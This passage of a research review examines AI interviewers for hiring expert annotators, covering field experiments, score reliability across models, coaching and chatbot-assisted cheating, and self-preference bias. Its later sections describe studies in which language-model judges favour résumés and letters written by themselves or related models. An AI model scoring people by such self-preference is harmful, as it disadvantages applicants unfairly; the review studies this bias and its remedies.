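After the experiment, on August 1, 2025, Jabarian became PSG's chief AI economist, an unpaid advisory post, and renewed a research partnership with the company for five years. PSG supplied the data but took no part in the analysis. The researchers had registered their design in advance, in *Voice AI and Job Interviews* (2025). This limited how freely they could pick favorable outcomes afterwards, although they uploaded a corrected analysis plan about two weeks into the experiment.

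Jabarian told Chicago Booth that voice AI currently suits structured jobs with many applicants. Vendors have many applicants. But while a recruiter can tell from a transcript whether someone speaks good English and can work night shifts, judging an answer about drug doses in liver disease takes medical knowledge. PSG left the judging to people, so the experiment supports using AI to ask everyone the same questions but doesn't show whether AI can grade an expert's answers.

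### AI scores against recruiters' scores

Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, compared AI and human judges of the same interviews. They advertised jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators in the United States and received 3,296 applications. They invited most applicants to a one-way interview, in which the platform shows a question, gives the applicant a minute to practice and records an answer of up to two minutes. The five questions were standard, such as how the applicant had reached a difficult goal. Nobody replies or asks follow-up questions, so the experience differs from talking to micro1's or Mercor's interviewer.

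The scoring software also differed, using RoBERTa, an older and much smaller kind of language model, to turn each transcript into numerical features. A second model then converted these features into a score from 0 to 5. It was trained on more than 125,000 interviews, each scored by two or three expert raters. Four professional recruiters scored the same 1,019 interviews using the same criteria. The researchers looked up the applicants on LinkedIn a year later.

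The AI's scores were better than the recruiters' at predicting who would find a new job. An applicant whose AI score was one standard deviation higher was 7.2 percentage points more likely to have a new job or role, compared with 3.9 points for the recruiters' scores. When the researchers used both scores together, the AI's scores kept almost all their predictive value, while the recruiters' scores lost most of theirs. The AI was also better at predicting which unemployed applicants would find work and who would hold a senior position.

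Neither the AI's scores nor the recruiters' scores were good predictors of who found a new job. The AI's scores explained 2.0 percent of the variation, a correlation of about 0.14, and the recruiters' scores explained 0.6 percent, a correlation of about 0.08. Even at a correlation of 0.14, most of the difference between two applicants' outcomes is unrelated to their scores, though a vendor with thousands of applicants can still gain from a weak predictor.

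Avery and colleagues attribute the recruiters' weaker performance partly to first impressions. A recruiter's score for the first answer correlated above 0.80 with the scores for each later answer, while the AI's scores for different answers correlated at around 0.5. Recruiters' scores also varied with the time of day. The AI had learned from several raters per interview across a very large number of interviews, so its score approximates the opinion of many people and contains less personal error than a single recruiter's. That may also explain the gap more simply, and the average of several recruiters might have done as well as the software.

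Later jobs are also a flawed test of the scores, because the scores may have influenced who got those jobs. More than 60 percent of the Fortune 100 used this interview platform, so some of the applicants' later employers may have used the same scoring software. The researchers worked with the platform, but all four list only university affiliations, and the Australian Research Council funded the study.

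### Who drops out

An interview can affect selection before anyone scores it, because many applicants do not complete it. In the second experiment, three quarters of the applicants whom micro1 invited did not finish the interview. In the experiment by Avery and colleagues, 40 percent completed the one-way interview. Of the 94 applicants invited to a live video interview with a person, 68 percent took part. In a control group that only had to click a link to confirm their interest, 85 percent did so. Compared with the control group, the one-way interview reduced continuation by 45 percentage points, or about 53 percent.

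AI scoring accounted for little of this. Applicants who learned that software would score their answers were 3 percentage points less likely to complete the interview than those who expected human scoring, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Video reduced completion by 6 points compared with audio. Women were 5.1 points less likely than men to complete one-way interviews, and in micro1's experiment they were about 1.5 points more likely to drop out.

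Aka and colleagues describe this deterrent effect as concentrated among the most qualified applicants, but the completion rates show something milder:

| Applicants | Click to confirm | Live interview | One-way interview |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | 85% | 68% | 40% |
| Postgraduate degree | 88% | 77% | 41% |
| 14 or more years of experience | 89% | 78% | 36% |
| Top tenth by résumé score | 92% | 71% | 44% |

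The one-way interview drove away many well-qualified people, at roughly the same rate as everyone else. Very experienced people were somewhat more reluctant, with a drop of 53 points from the click to the one-way interview. The live-interview figures in the last two rows come from a handful of people and could be far off.

micro1's data fit this pattern better than the two papers' summaries suggest. Aka and colleagues found that each additional year of experience raised the chance of dropping out by 0.3 to 0.4 points, so ten more years would add three or four points. They also tested whether people who were likely to pass the AI interview were more or less likely to take it. From the applicants who had finished, they trained a model to predict who would pass, and applied it to everyone. After allowing for résumé score and background, they found no clear link between predicted success and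 dropping out.

That test can detect only differences that appear in an application. Together, the characteristics the researchers observed explained less than 1 percent of the variation in who dropped out. An excellent engineer with an ordinary résumé who could not spare 40 minutes would look the same in these data as a poor engineer who gave up. So the result does not rule out that the AI interview causes some of the best applicants to drop out.

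Five months later, 21.1 percent of applicants who had taken the AI interview and failed it listed a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 16.0 percent of those who had never finished it. Aka and colleagues infer that people who complete the interview are searching harder for work. The difference would also fit senior professionals who are content with their jobs and apply out of curiosity, since they would abandon the interview and stay with their employers.

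Which of these accounts is right matters a great deal to a vendor. Suppose 1,000 specialists apply, 100 of them outstanding. If a quarter of the applicants finish the interview, regardless of quality, the vendor gets 250 candidates, 25 of them outstanding, and the average quality is unchanged. The vendor would have trouble only in rare fields, where a pool of 40 pediatric cardiologists might shrink to 10. But if only a tenth of the outstanding applicants finish, while a quarter of the others still do, the vendor gets 235 candidates, 10 of them outstanding, and the outstanding share falls from 10 percent to about 4. The vendor might never notice the loss, because it would see only the completed interviews.

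Busy senior experts have more reason to drop out than the junior engineers in these studies. In the second micro1 experiment, applicants spent about 53 hours in interviews for every hour of recruiters' time that the AI saved. If the applicants had been specialists whose time was worth $100 an hour, they would have given up $5,300 worth of time to save the vendor one hour of recruiters' time, which cost $55. The experts who remain may disproportionately be people between jobs. A laboratory that wants the views of practicing surgeons might therefore get fewer of them than it expects, though the experts who remain need not be worse judges of an AI's answers.

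Among applicants in the Philippines who were offered a choice of interviewer and made one, 78 percent picked the AI. Those who asked for a human did slightly better on both tests, averaging 3.37 against 3.14 on the six-level language scale and 49.8 against 47.5 out of 100 on reasoning. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a later analysis by Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi, who concluded that employers can infer ability from this choice, to the disadvantage of weaker applicants. The evidence is only indirect for Mercor, which offers no human alternative. If able experts also tend to prefer human interviewers, Mercor may lose a few of them, though preferring a human doesn't mean they would refuse an AI interview.

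Some of the reluctance might be avoidable. Avery and colleagues asked 606 people with relevant skills to imagine an invitation to either a one-way or a live interview. Those who imagined the one-way interview thought the employer had invited 35 percent of applicants, compared with 21 percent for the live interview, and they rated the process as less fair. People's stated willingness to take part averaged 6.5 out of 10 when the researchers said that 75 percent of applicants had been invited, and 8.5 when they said 3 percent. A vendor might therefore lose fewer senior experts by checking credentials first, inviting fewer people and telling them so. The lower fairness ratings may be specific to one-way recordings, because Jabarian and Henkel's applicants rated a conversation with the AI about as fair as one with a recruiter.

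### Why these outcomes are poor substitutes for good feedback

In each experiment, the researchers judged the interview by outcomes that employers care about. None of the experiments measured how well the interview predicts performance in annotation work.

Passing a second interview comes closest to measuring annotation skill, since a hiring manager with technical knowledge at least examines what the candidate knows. But the two interviews can agree because people who explain themselves well under pressure do well in both, whereas annotators mostly read and write alone. Suppose one physician speaks fluently about liver disease but skims a set of chatbot answers and catches 8 of 20 dangerous errors, while another speaks haltingly but catches 18. The AI interviewer and the hiring manager might both rate the first physician higher, and their agreement would look like evidence that the AI interview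 identifies good annotators.

One-month retention is useful to a call center, where replacing people is expensive. It is a poor guide to annotators' quality because projects can end within days, as at Mercor, and people may stay because they need the money. Customer-service productivity shows how well workers serve customers, which is a different skill from finding the flaw in a persuasive legal brief.

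Whether a candidate has a new job a year later depends mostly on what other employers wanted. They may have valued confidence, a famous former employer or a willingness to relocate, none of which helps a laboratory correct a model.

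## Measurement studies: what an interview score captures

Personnel psychologists test a hiring method by scoring a group of people with it, then checking how closely the scores track a measure of how well those people do the job, most often a supervisor's rating. Frank Schmidt and John Hunter (1998) pooled 85 years of such research in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, which became the standard reference. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, went back over the evidence and lowered most of the correlations:

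| Method | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |

In a structured interview, interviewers ask every candidate the same job-related questions and score the answers against set criteria. In a work sample, candidates do part of the job. If a company takes the top-scoring half of candidates from a structured interview, a correlation of 0.42 between scores and job performance means that about 64 percent of them will be in the better-performing half of workers. The figure would be about 56 percent with an unstructured interview and 50 percent with random selection.

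Vendors' AI interviews are closer to the structured kind, and micro1's annotation test is a work sample, so both are types of assessment with a fair record. But these averages come mostly from people scoring other people for ordinary jobs. They don't show how well the methods work when a language model does the scoring, or when the job is to find mistakes in a model's answers.

### Why validity looks low among people already hired

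The two summaries differ largely in how they correct for range restriction, the psychologists' term for the shrinkage described earlier, which occurs because a company sees the work only of people it hired. The formula given for Mercor's case calculates the shrinkage, and the same formula run backward estimates the correlation among everyone interviewed:

r_c = rU / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

Here r is the correlation among those hired. U is the standard deviation of scores among everyone interviewed, divided by the standard deviation among those hired, so it is the reciprocal of the u in the earlier formula. If r is 0.2 and U is 2, then

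r_c = 0.4 / √(1 + 0.04 × 3) = 0.4 / 1.058 ≈ 0.38.

A vendor that found a correlation of 0.2 among its annotators might therefore have a respectable interview.

The correction assumes that performance rises linearly with the score, with the same scatter at every score, and that the company selected annotators on the score alone. It also magnifies chance error. With 100 annotators, a correlation of 0.2 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0 to 0.38, which the correction widens to 0.01 to 0.64.

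Sackett and colleagues objected that earlier researchers had applied large values of U to studies that did not warrant them. In many studies, the test-takers are existing employees whom the company hired by other means, so their scores are hardly restricted. *Developing and Validating Automated Scoring for an Audio Constructed Response Simulation* is one such study, in which 3,174 recent hires at a technology company took a spoken job simulation. If the true U in such a study were 1.2, correction would raise the same 0.2 only to 0.24. A vendor that wants to correct its own figures needs the scores of the people it rejected, which it should have on file.

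### Whether the same answer gets the same score

Most of the evidence from real candidates comes from the field experiments already described, including the outside developer's check of micro1's ratings. Other researchers have used borrowed or invented answers, which let them run a scorer many times on identical text but can't show who would do good work.

According to Alsayed's *When AI Should Not Decide* (2026), a paper by Stockdale, Hickman and Liu (2026) in the Journal of Applied Psychology studied how interview scores depend on the model, the prompt and the design of the evaluation. *Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* (2026) is an audit that measured the effect of the model. Nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rated answers to ten common interview questions, such as how the candidate had dealt with a conflict at work. Each question had one answer, taken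 from a popular list of interview preparation material. Each model played an interviewer at Google, Meta or Amazon and chose one of five ratings from No Hire to Strong Hire. Repeating this 10 to 50 times per combination produced 4,600 ratings.

The audit measures reliability with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between answers rather than from rerunning the model. Reliability ranged from 0.16 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.85 for GPT-5.4-pro. The text reports only one model above 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability, but the table shows three. At a reliability of 0.16, a score cannot correlate above 0.4 with anything, including the quality of someone's feedback.

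Intraclass correlation can mislead on its own, because it depends on how widely a model's ratings vary from one answer to another. A vendor would also need to know how often the model repeats its rating exactly. Gemini 3 Flash gave the same rating in every rerun for only 20 percent of cases, yet its intraclass correlation was 0.73, because it rated some answers much higher than others. GPT-5.4-mini gave the same rating in every rerun for 60 to 80 percent of cases, but its correlation was only 0.34, because it rated nearly every answer the same.

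Random variation is easy to reduce by averaging repeated runs. If the errors in separate runs are independent, averaging k runs raises a reliability of ρ to kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), so ten runs would raise 0.16 to 0.66. Averaging does not remove a bias that appears in every run.

Scores can also change when a vendor changes models. GPT-5.4-pro rated the answers about conflict and tough feedback Leaning No Hire every time, while GPT-5.4-mini rated the same answers Leaning Hire every time. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-pro also ranked the ten answers quite differently, with a rank correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.87 for Claude Haiku and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The audit concludes that models from one company can disagree more than models from rival companies, but this is based on a single pair of models and ten answers, and two Gemini models reached 0.94. Mercor stores interview results and reuses them for later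 applications. If it upgraded its scoring model between interviews, two physicians applying for the same project could have been scored by different standards.

The audit's design also doesn't support its claim that the same answer received grades two apart depending on the type of question. Every question had a different answer, so the gap may simply reflect differences in the quality of the answers.

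### Bunched scores and fixed pass marks

The audit's name refers to how the models used the five-point scale. They chose Leaning Hire for 77.2 percent of ratings, Leaning No Hire for 14.0 percent and Hire for 8.4 percent. They almost never chose Strong Hire and never chose No Hire. Their ratings carried about as much information as ratings on a two-point scale with both points used equally often.

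The answers all came from one well-liked list, so a good interviewer might also have given them similar scores. No human interviewers rated them, so there is no way to check. The similar scores would be alarming if the answers had ranged from terrible to superb.

School-style essay grading gives a clearer test because human scores can cover the full range. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026) found that models gave an average of 4.00 to essays that people scored 6 and 2.15 to essays that people scored 1, shrinking a five-point gap to less than two. Some shrinkage is inevitable between any two graders who agree imperfectly, but these models almost never used the ends of the scale. The median model gave the same score as people to only 3 percent of the essays that people scored 5 or 6. However, the models' scores were less closely tied to essay length, with a median correlation of 0.42 against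 0.73 for the human scores, so a long-winded candidate might gain less from a model than from a person.

Compression matters a great deal to a vendor with a fixed pass mark, like the Mid-level rating that micro1 required in three programming skills. It has little effect on a vendor that ranks its candidates and takes the top 5 percent, unless too many of them tie. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), a study of how to measure AI's usefulness across occupations, compared workers' and models' ratings of the same responses. The workers rated 61.1 percent of the responses acceptable. With the same cutoff, the models accepted between 3.0 and 97.9 percent, with a median of 43.9. Matching a scorer's average to the workers' isn't enough to fix this. One simple text-matching program had almost exactly the same average as the workers but accepted only 43.5 percent. A vendor has to set its pass mark separately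 for each model, using people whose ability it already knows.

### When an answer is too thin to judge

A micro1 interview allows five to seven minutes per skill. A cardiologist who spends that time on one arrhythmia may never mention drug interactions, and the scorer has to decide whether the cardiologist doesn't know about them or just didn't bring them up. Alsayed tested what happens when a scorer can decline to make that judgment.

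GPT-5.4-mini wrote 540 interview answers about software engineering, customer support and operations. For each of 60 scenarios, it wrote answers meant to show competence, answers meant to show bad practice and answers meant to leave the matter open, each in three styles of wording. Models then graded each answer on three criteria. One method used scores from 1 to 4 and deferred the decision if the average was middling. Another labelled the evidence on each criterion as positive, negative or insufficient. The strictest method also checked that the quotations used as evidence appeared in the answer, and it deferred all three wordings of an answer unless they led to the same verdict. In the final test of 216 answers, the results were:

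| Method | Answers decided | Decisions that differed from the reference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scores only | 71.3% | 3 of 154 (1.9%) |
| Evidence labels | 92.6% | 9 of 200 (4.5%) |
| Labels, quotation check and consistency check | 85.2% | 7 of 184 (3.8%) |

Using evidence labels produced 46 more decisions than using scores alone, but also six more disagreements with the reference. About one in eight of the additional decisions therefore differed from the reference, compared with one in 50 for the easier cases. All six candidates whom the label method advanced against the reference had given answers designed to be inconclusive. The consistency check withheld 11 further decisions, but ten of them had agreed with the reference.

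The low percentages shouldn't reassure anyone much, because they measure agreement among models. The reference verdicts came largely from AI-assisted labelling by the same family of models that wrote the answers. In an earlier round of 216 answers, the evidence-label method disagreed 13.1 percent of the time. The pattern is more useful than the rates, because it suggests that a scorer's mistakes are concentrated where candidates have said too little. An AI interviewer could then ask another question, which a one-way recording doesn't allow.

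### Interviews with simulated applicants

In *Beyond the Resumé*, Stuart, Kaneko and Baldwin (2026) built an interviewer that asks questions to fill gaps in what is known about an applicant. For each skill on a rubric, a judge model estimates the probabilities that the applicant's level is low, medium or high. It bases its first estimates on the résumé and updates them after each answer, while another model uses the rubric to choose questions. If the answers stop changing the estimates, further questions would probably add little.

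The test used 180 simulated applicants in graphic design, sales and machine learning, made by pairing each of 30 real résumés with six invented ability profiles. GPT-5 played the applicant, the interviewer and the judge. The first answer shifted an average of about 6 percentage points of probability per skill in the judge's estimates, and the twelfth shifted about 2. After the twelfth answer, the judge's estimates matched the correct profile 76.1 percent of the time. Before the interview, the figure was necessarily one in six, or 16.7 percent, because each résumé was paired with all six profiles and so gave no clue to the correct one.

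A side test of the judge may be more useful to vendors. Stuart and colleagues added turns that should not have changed the judge's estimates, in which the applicant boasted, repeated an earlier point or said something irrelevant. When the judge reread the whole transcript each time, its estimates stayed steady in at most 2 percent of these tests. When it was also given its previous estimates, they stayed steady in 87 to 100 percent. Without those previous estimates, the judge did as badly on irrelevant remarks as on boasting, so its estimates probably changed because it was rereading the transcript, not because of the boasts.

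Real specialists are harder to assess than these applicants, who answered from the same rubric the judge used to grade them. *Modular AI-Powered Interviewer with Dynamic Question Generation and Expertise Profiling* (Adeseye, Isoaho and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot with real people, in which an AI interviewer sorted 41 testers into four levels, from Novice to Expert, by their terminology, depth of insight and academic relevance. The testers reported high satisfaction, but that doesn't show whether the labels were right. A grader that rewards terminology may overrate a medical writer who knows the vocabulary and underrate a surgeon who talks plainly.

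### Judging someone who knows more than the model

Vendors hire experts to catch errors that models make, so a good candidate should get some questions right that the AI interviewer would get wrong. The interview can still rank candidates correctly despite those errors. Suppose a model writes the answer key for 100 yes-or-no cardiology questions and gets ten wrong. A cardiologist who answers all 100 correctly scores 90, and a weaker candidate who makes 15 mistakes, unrelated to the model's, scores about 78. But a third candidate who makes only the same ten mistakes as the model scores 100 and ranks above the cardiologist.

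Much professional judgment can't be checked against an answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on one such task, judging proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale, with high confidence. Other researchers' scores favored the same proposal an estimated 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time, and the other models' results were indistinguishable from guessing. Each model's figure has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

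Baig and colleagues also had models score proposals one at a time, as an interviewer scores candidates, and Fable 5 got 58 percent. When they showed models two proposals, swapping the order changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points.

One of the models' weaknesses seems likely to affect interviews too. Each proposal answered a question about a research problem, and the models gave too much weight to how well it answered that question, although both they and the researchers were instructed not to. Fable 5 was right on 69 percent of the 74 pairs that answered different questions. Since it was right on 60 percent overall, it must have been right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that answered the same question. An interviewer with this weakness would favor a lawyer who neatly answers the question over one who points out that it rests on a misreading of the statute.

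Models that were strong at other work did not always judge well here. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although Baig and colleagues point out that both were at the frontier on general tests of AI agents. Longer reasoning raised Fable 5's score from 48 percent at low effort to 60 percent at the maximum, but no other model gained from it in both formats.

The human standard is shaky, since researchers agreed with one another's preferences only 53 percent of the time before discussion and filtering. They had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each, plus an hour of discussion. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models in *TASTE* had the resources to form a considered opinion. Some of the models' apparent errors may therefore be reasonable disagreements with hurried people.

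A model can also be good at doing research without being good at judging it. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) compared how efficiently models and 24 human experts designed experiments for open-ended problems in AI research. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing as the best experts to reach the same result. But a model running experiments can use the results to correct itself, while an interviewer has to judge an answer on the spot.

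Prompts strongly affect such judgments. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), the older open model LLaMA-3.3-70B correctly classified all the research proposals that experts considered sound but only 5.4 percent of those they considered unsound. With a more aggressive prompt, it caught 55.6 percent of the unsound proposals but passed only 74.4 percent of the sound ones. A vendor could make a lenient AI interviewer harsh by rewriting a few sentences of its prompt, without applicants knowing.

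Medicine and law should be partly easier because many of their questions have settled answers that a model can check. A model can probably tell whether a physician knows the maximum dose of paracetamol. It will have more trouble with cases on which professionals disagree. These are common, as *ClinAlign* showed when its physicians frequently split their votes. Current models already handle the settled questions well, so laboratories most need experts for the disputed ones, where an interview score is least reliable.

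### Coaching, retakes and borrowed answers

Every answer in the *Scale Collapse* audit came from a public interview preparation list with more than 8,000 stars on the software site GitHub, so the audit also shows how coached answers score. The models rated these answers Leaning Hire or better 86 percent of the time but rarely gave a full Hire. A candidate who had memorized the list would probably pass if the cutoff were Leaning Hire and fail if it were Hire, at least with general questions about work. Follow-up questions about a candidate's own cases are harder to rehearse.

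Retakes help candidates even if they learn nothing in between. A candidate whose true level is one standard error (the typical size of the score's random variation) below the pass mark will pass by luck in 16 percent of attempts. Mercor allows three retakes, which raises this candidate's chance of passing at least once to 50 percent if the four attempts are independent. Retakes also help capable but nervous experts, so they correct some wrongful rejections while creating some wrongful passes. Averaging the attempts would keep most of the benefit, whereas accepting the best one rewards persistence.

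Live help from a chatbot is a bigger threat. A small, cheap model wrote all 216 answers in Alsayed's final test, with instructions to make two thirds of them deficient or incomplete. Even so, 128 were good enough to advance according to the reference verdicts. Someone with no experience could plausibly pass this type of interview by reading such answers aloud.

Models do worse when a test has no obviously good answer. Fu and Shi (2025), in *You Are Rejected!*, gave 12 models a personality questionnaire used in hiring software engineers, and all of them failed. They tended to agree with any positive statement, whereas the reference answer to "I long for success" was only 3 out of 9. The models also gave very similar answers, which might help a vendor notice that many candidates were using AI. But the questionnaire has little in common with an interview about cardiology, and the models are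 from 2025.

Camera and screen monitoring makes cheating harder, though a second device out of view may escape it. If a qualified friend takes the interview in the candidate's place, the score would measure the friend's ability. An ordinary employer would soon find out that a new engineer can't program, but a laboratory may take longer to notice an unqualified annotator. An annotator who used a chatbot to pass the interview can also use it for the work, and the feedback will look competent while containing the model's judgments.

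### The missing criterion

None of these studies followed real candidates into annotation work, so they leave open whether experts with higher interview scores give better training feedback (the interview's criterion validity). *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026), a review of AI recruitment, argues that each type of evidence supports only a limited claim, and that a better result on stored data does not prove better hiring or job performance.

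Feedback quality is hard to measure. A vendor could mix questions with known answers into an annotator's work, but those questions cover only the settled part of a field. Scoring annotators by their agreement with one another covers the unsettled part, but it penalizes a physician who spots something the others missed. If a model related to the AI interviewer grades the feedback, its scores can match the interview scores because the two models share a bias unrelated to quality, such as self-preference.

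An outside panel avoids most of these problems. *From Text to Insight* (2026), a study in *Personnel Psychology*, compared ratings by models and by individual people on 744 written pieces of ordinary office work with the consensus of external experts. A vendor could do the same with a sample of its annotators' work, provided the panel saw neither the interview scores nor the model's assessment.

A study needs about 194 annotators doing the same type of task to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2 at the usual 5 percent significance level. If noise in the panel's ratings lowers the observed correlation to 0.15, it needs about 350. Both samples are small compared with the 30,000 contractors Mercor hired in 2025.

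## Controlled experiments: whether model preferences affect who is chosen

Comparing interview scores with later feedback could show how well an AI interviewer selects annotators, but controlled experiments are better at showing what it responds to in a candidate. Researchers change one feature of an application, such as the name or the author of the prose, keep everything else the same, and see whether the decision changes. Most of these experiments use résumés or invented answers, and none involves selecting people to supply training feedback.

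A model's preferences could affect who passes by four routes, which researchers have tested to very different degrees:

| Route | What might happen | Tests so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Style | The model favors text that reads like its own, so a lawyer who polished her application with a chatbot beats one who didn't. | Many, on résumés and cover letters |
| Agreement | The model favors answers that match its beliefs, so a physician who shares its view of a disputed treatment beats one who doesn't. | Few, mainly on résumés that express opinions about AI |
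| Questions | The model asks questions that suit some candidates, so one cardiologist gets a chance to show her knowledge and another doesn't. | Little direct evidence |
| Groups | The model scores accents, dialects or groups differently, so an Indian engineer scores lower than a British one for the same answer. | Many on résumés, a few on interview answers |

### Résumés rewritten by the model that judges them

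In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) tested the style route with 2,245 résumés from 24 occupations, which job seekers had written before generative AI was common. The researchers removed each résumé's short summary of the applicant's strengths, gave the rest to a language model and asked for a new summary of 30 to 80 words. They did this with nine models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3.3-70B. They then showed each model its own summary and the human one in random order, without the rest of the résumé, and asked it to pick the stronger candidate.

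The researchers define bias as the share of choices that went to the model's own summary minus the share that went to the human one. A bias of 82 percent means the model picked its own summary about 91 times in 100 and the human one about 9 times. Before any adjustment for summary quality, eight of the nine models favored their own summaries, with biases of 26 to 98 percent.

Some of that gap could be deserved, because a model may write better than the average job seeker. Xu and colleagues therefore fitted a conditional logistic regression, which compares two summaries of the same person. It estimates how much a summary gains from being the evaluator's own work, after allowing for length, vocabulary, tone, grammar and similarity to the rest of the résumé. The estimate, β, converts to a bias as follows:

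bias = (e^β − 1) / (e^β + 1)

For GPT-4o, β was 2.305, which gives a bias of 9.02 / 11.02, or 82 percent. The larger models' biases ranged from 67 to 82 percent. Mistral-7B's bias was 28 percent and LLaMA-3.2-3B's was 11.6 percent. The researchers detected no bias in the smallest model, LLaMA-3.2-1B.

These controls mostly capture how a summary reads rather than how much it tells an employer. In one of the paper's examples, the human-written summary describes an applicant who wants a customer service job and solves problems quickly. GPT-4o's version adds a degree, a second language and experience in four kinds of work. An evaluator that saw only the summaries could reasonably prefer GPT-4o's version.

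Two further checks suggest that information does not fully explain the preference. When the models only polished the existing summaries, without changing the qualifications, most still preferred their own versions, though generally less strongly. The researchers also had 18 people judge 30 pairs each without knowing who wrote each summary. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3.3-70B tended to choose their own summaries even where people thought the human one was better. The preference therefore seems real, but the figures of 67 to 82 percent may overstate how much of it is due to style.

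A model that prefers its own text to a person's may simply prefer chatbot prose in general. When Xu and colleagues compared models with one another and controlled for quality, DeepSeek-V3 favored its own summaries over LLaMA-3.3-70B's by 15.5 percent and over GPT-4o's by 12 percent. LLaMA showed little preference, and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own. When human judgments were the standard of quality, none of the three had a statistically significant bias. An applicant would probably get most of the benefit from using any good chatbot, and only a little more from guessing which one the employer uses.

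To estimate the effect on hiring, the researchers simulated shortlists. They drew five candidates, put the human and AI versions of each résumé into a pool of ten, and asked a model to choose four finalists. They did this 30 times for each occupation. Without bias, each kind of résumé would take two places on average. Applicants who used the evaluator's model were 23 to 60 percent more likely to make the shortlist. The advantage was largest in fields such as sales and accounting and smallest in fields such as agriculture.

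If those figures are ordinary ratios, the AI versions took about 2.2 to 2.5 of the four places. If they are differences between two probabilities, which is how the paper uses "more likely" elsewhere, the AI versions took between 2.6 and 3.5. A real applicant's advantage could be quite different, because half of each pool had used exactly the same model as the employer and all the candidates were competing with copies of themselves.

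### Two remedies

Xu and colleagues tried two ways of reducing the bias. One was a prompt telling the evaluator not to consider whether a person or an AI had written a résumé. The other was a majority vote among the evaluator and two small models, LLaMA-3.2-1B and LLaMA-3.2-3B, which had shown little self-preference.

| Bias toward own summary | GPT-4o | LLaMA-3.3-70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
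| No remedy | 82% | 79% | 72% |
| Prompt | 61% | 30% | 60% |
| Majority vote | 30% | 23% | 29% |

The paper's abstract reports reductions of more than 50 percent in many cases, while its introduction gives a range of 17 to 63 percent. In the detailed results, the prompt reduced the bias by 17 to 62 percent and voting reduced it by 60 to 71 percent. Voting therefore reduced the bias by more than half with all three models, but the prompt did so only with LLaMA. The introduction's range leaves out the largest reduction, which was 71 percent for voting with LLaMA.

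Voting is also less impressive than the table suggests. If the two small models had chosen at random, they would have outvoted the evaluator a quarter of the time, cutting GPT-4o's bias from 82 to 41 percent. The real panel did somewhat better, cutting it to 30 percent. But random votes overturn a model's good judgments as often as its bad ones, and the researchers don't report how voting affected the quality of the choices. A vendor that copied this method might get an interviewer that is fairer but worse at recognizing expertise.

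### Recognition or familiarity

Both remedies are based on the idea that a model favors its own text because it recognizes the text as its own. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in 2024 that models such as GPT-4 and LLaMA 2 could distinguish their own writing from other text to some extent, and that the better a model was at this, the more it favored its own writing.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri offered a rival explanation the same year, which does not require recognition. On their account, models favor text that they find predictable, and a model's own text is predictable to it. The usual measure is perplexity. If a text has n words and the model gave probability p to each word as it came, then

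perplexity = e^(−(1/n) Σ ln p)

A text has a perplexity of 5 if every word in it had a probability of one in five, and 50 if each had a probability of one in fifty.

The two explanations have different implications for interviews. If recognition is the cause, candidates who read out a chatbot's answers benefit most. If familiarity is the cause, people whose natural speech is predictable to the model also benefit, and a surgeon may lose marks for a correct but unusual answer.

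Recent tests don't fully support either explanation. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared outputs that a judge found about equally predictable. If familiarity were the whole cause, the ratio should have been 1, meaning no preference. Among the most predictable outputs, it was 1.48 on a programming test but only 1.03 on HealthBench, the set of health questions. Judges also favored their own outputs more when they correctly identified them as their own, which fits the recognition explanation.

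*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) had models evaluate selections instead of prose, which removed any trace of writing style. The models showed no significant self-preference after the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge. But labels identifying who had produced an item changed its score even though the item was the same, which familiarity cannot explain. Labels are easy to keep out of an interview transcript, so this bias should matter less to vendors.

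Using a different model from the same developer may not solve the problem. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews research in which judges favored the output of related models, including when scoring with rubrics.

### Newer models and fuller applications

*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 500 candidates, 50 for each of ten jobs. Nine of the models then scored the applications from 1 to 10, sometimes from the letter alone and sometimes with the candidate's CV as well.

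When the evaluators saw only the letter, candidates whose letters were written by Gemini 3.5 Flash, the most popular writer, scored 0.45 points above average, and those with letters by the least popular writer scored 0.53 points below. When the evaluators also saw the CV, the largest advantage fell to 0.12 points, and self-preference was strongest in DeepSeek V4 Flash, at 0.22 points, and practically absent in Claude Haiku 4.5. On the CV alone, well-matched candidates scored 2.25 points higher than moderately matched ones, a difference about ten times the strongest self-preference.

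This does not contradict the large biases that Xu and colleagues found, because Pagan and colleagues used no letters written by people. They tested whether a model prefers its own prose to another model's, a comparison on which the earlier results were also weak and mixed. But Pagan and colleagues do show how much the effect shrinks when an evaluator has facts to consider. In the earlier experiment, the evaluators saw only short summaries.

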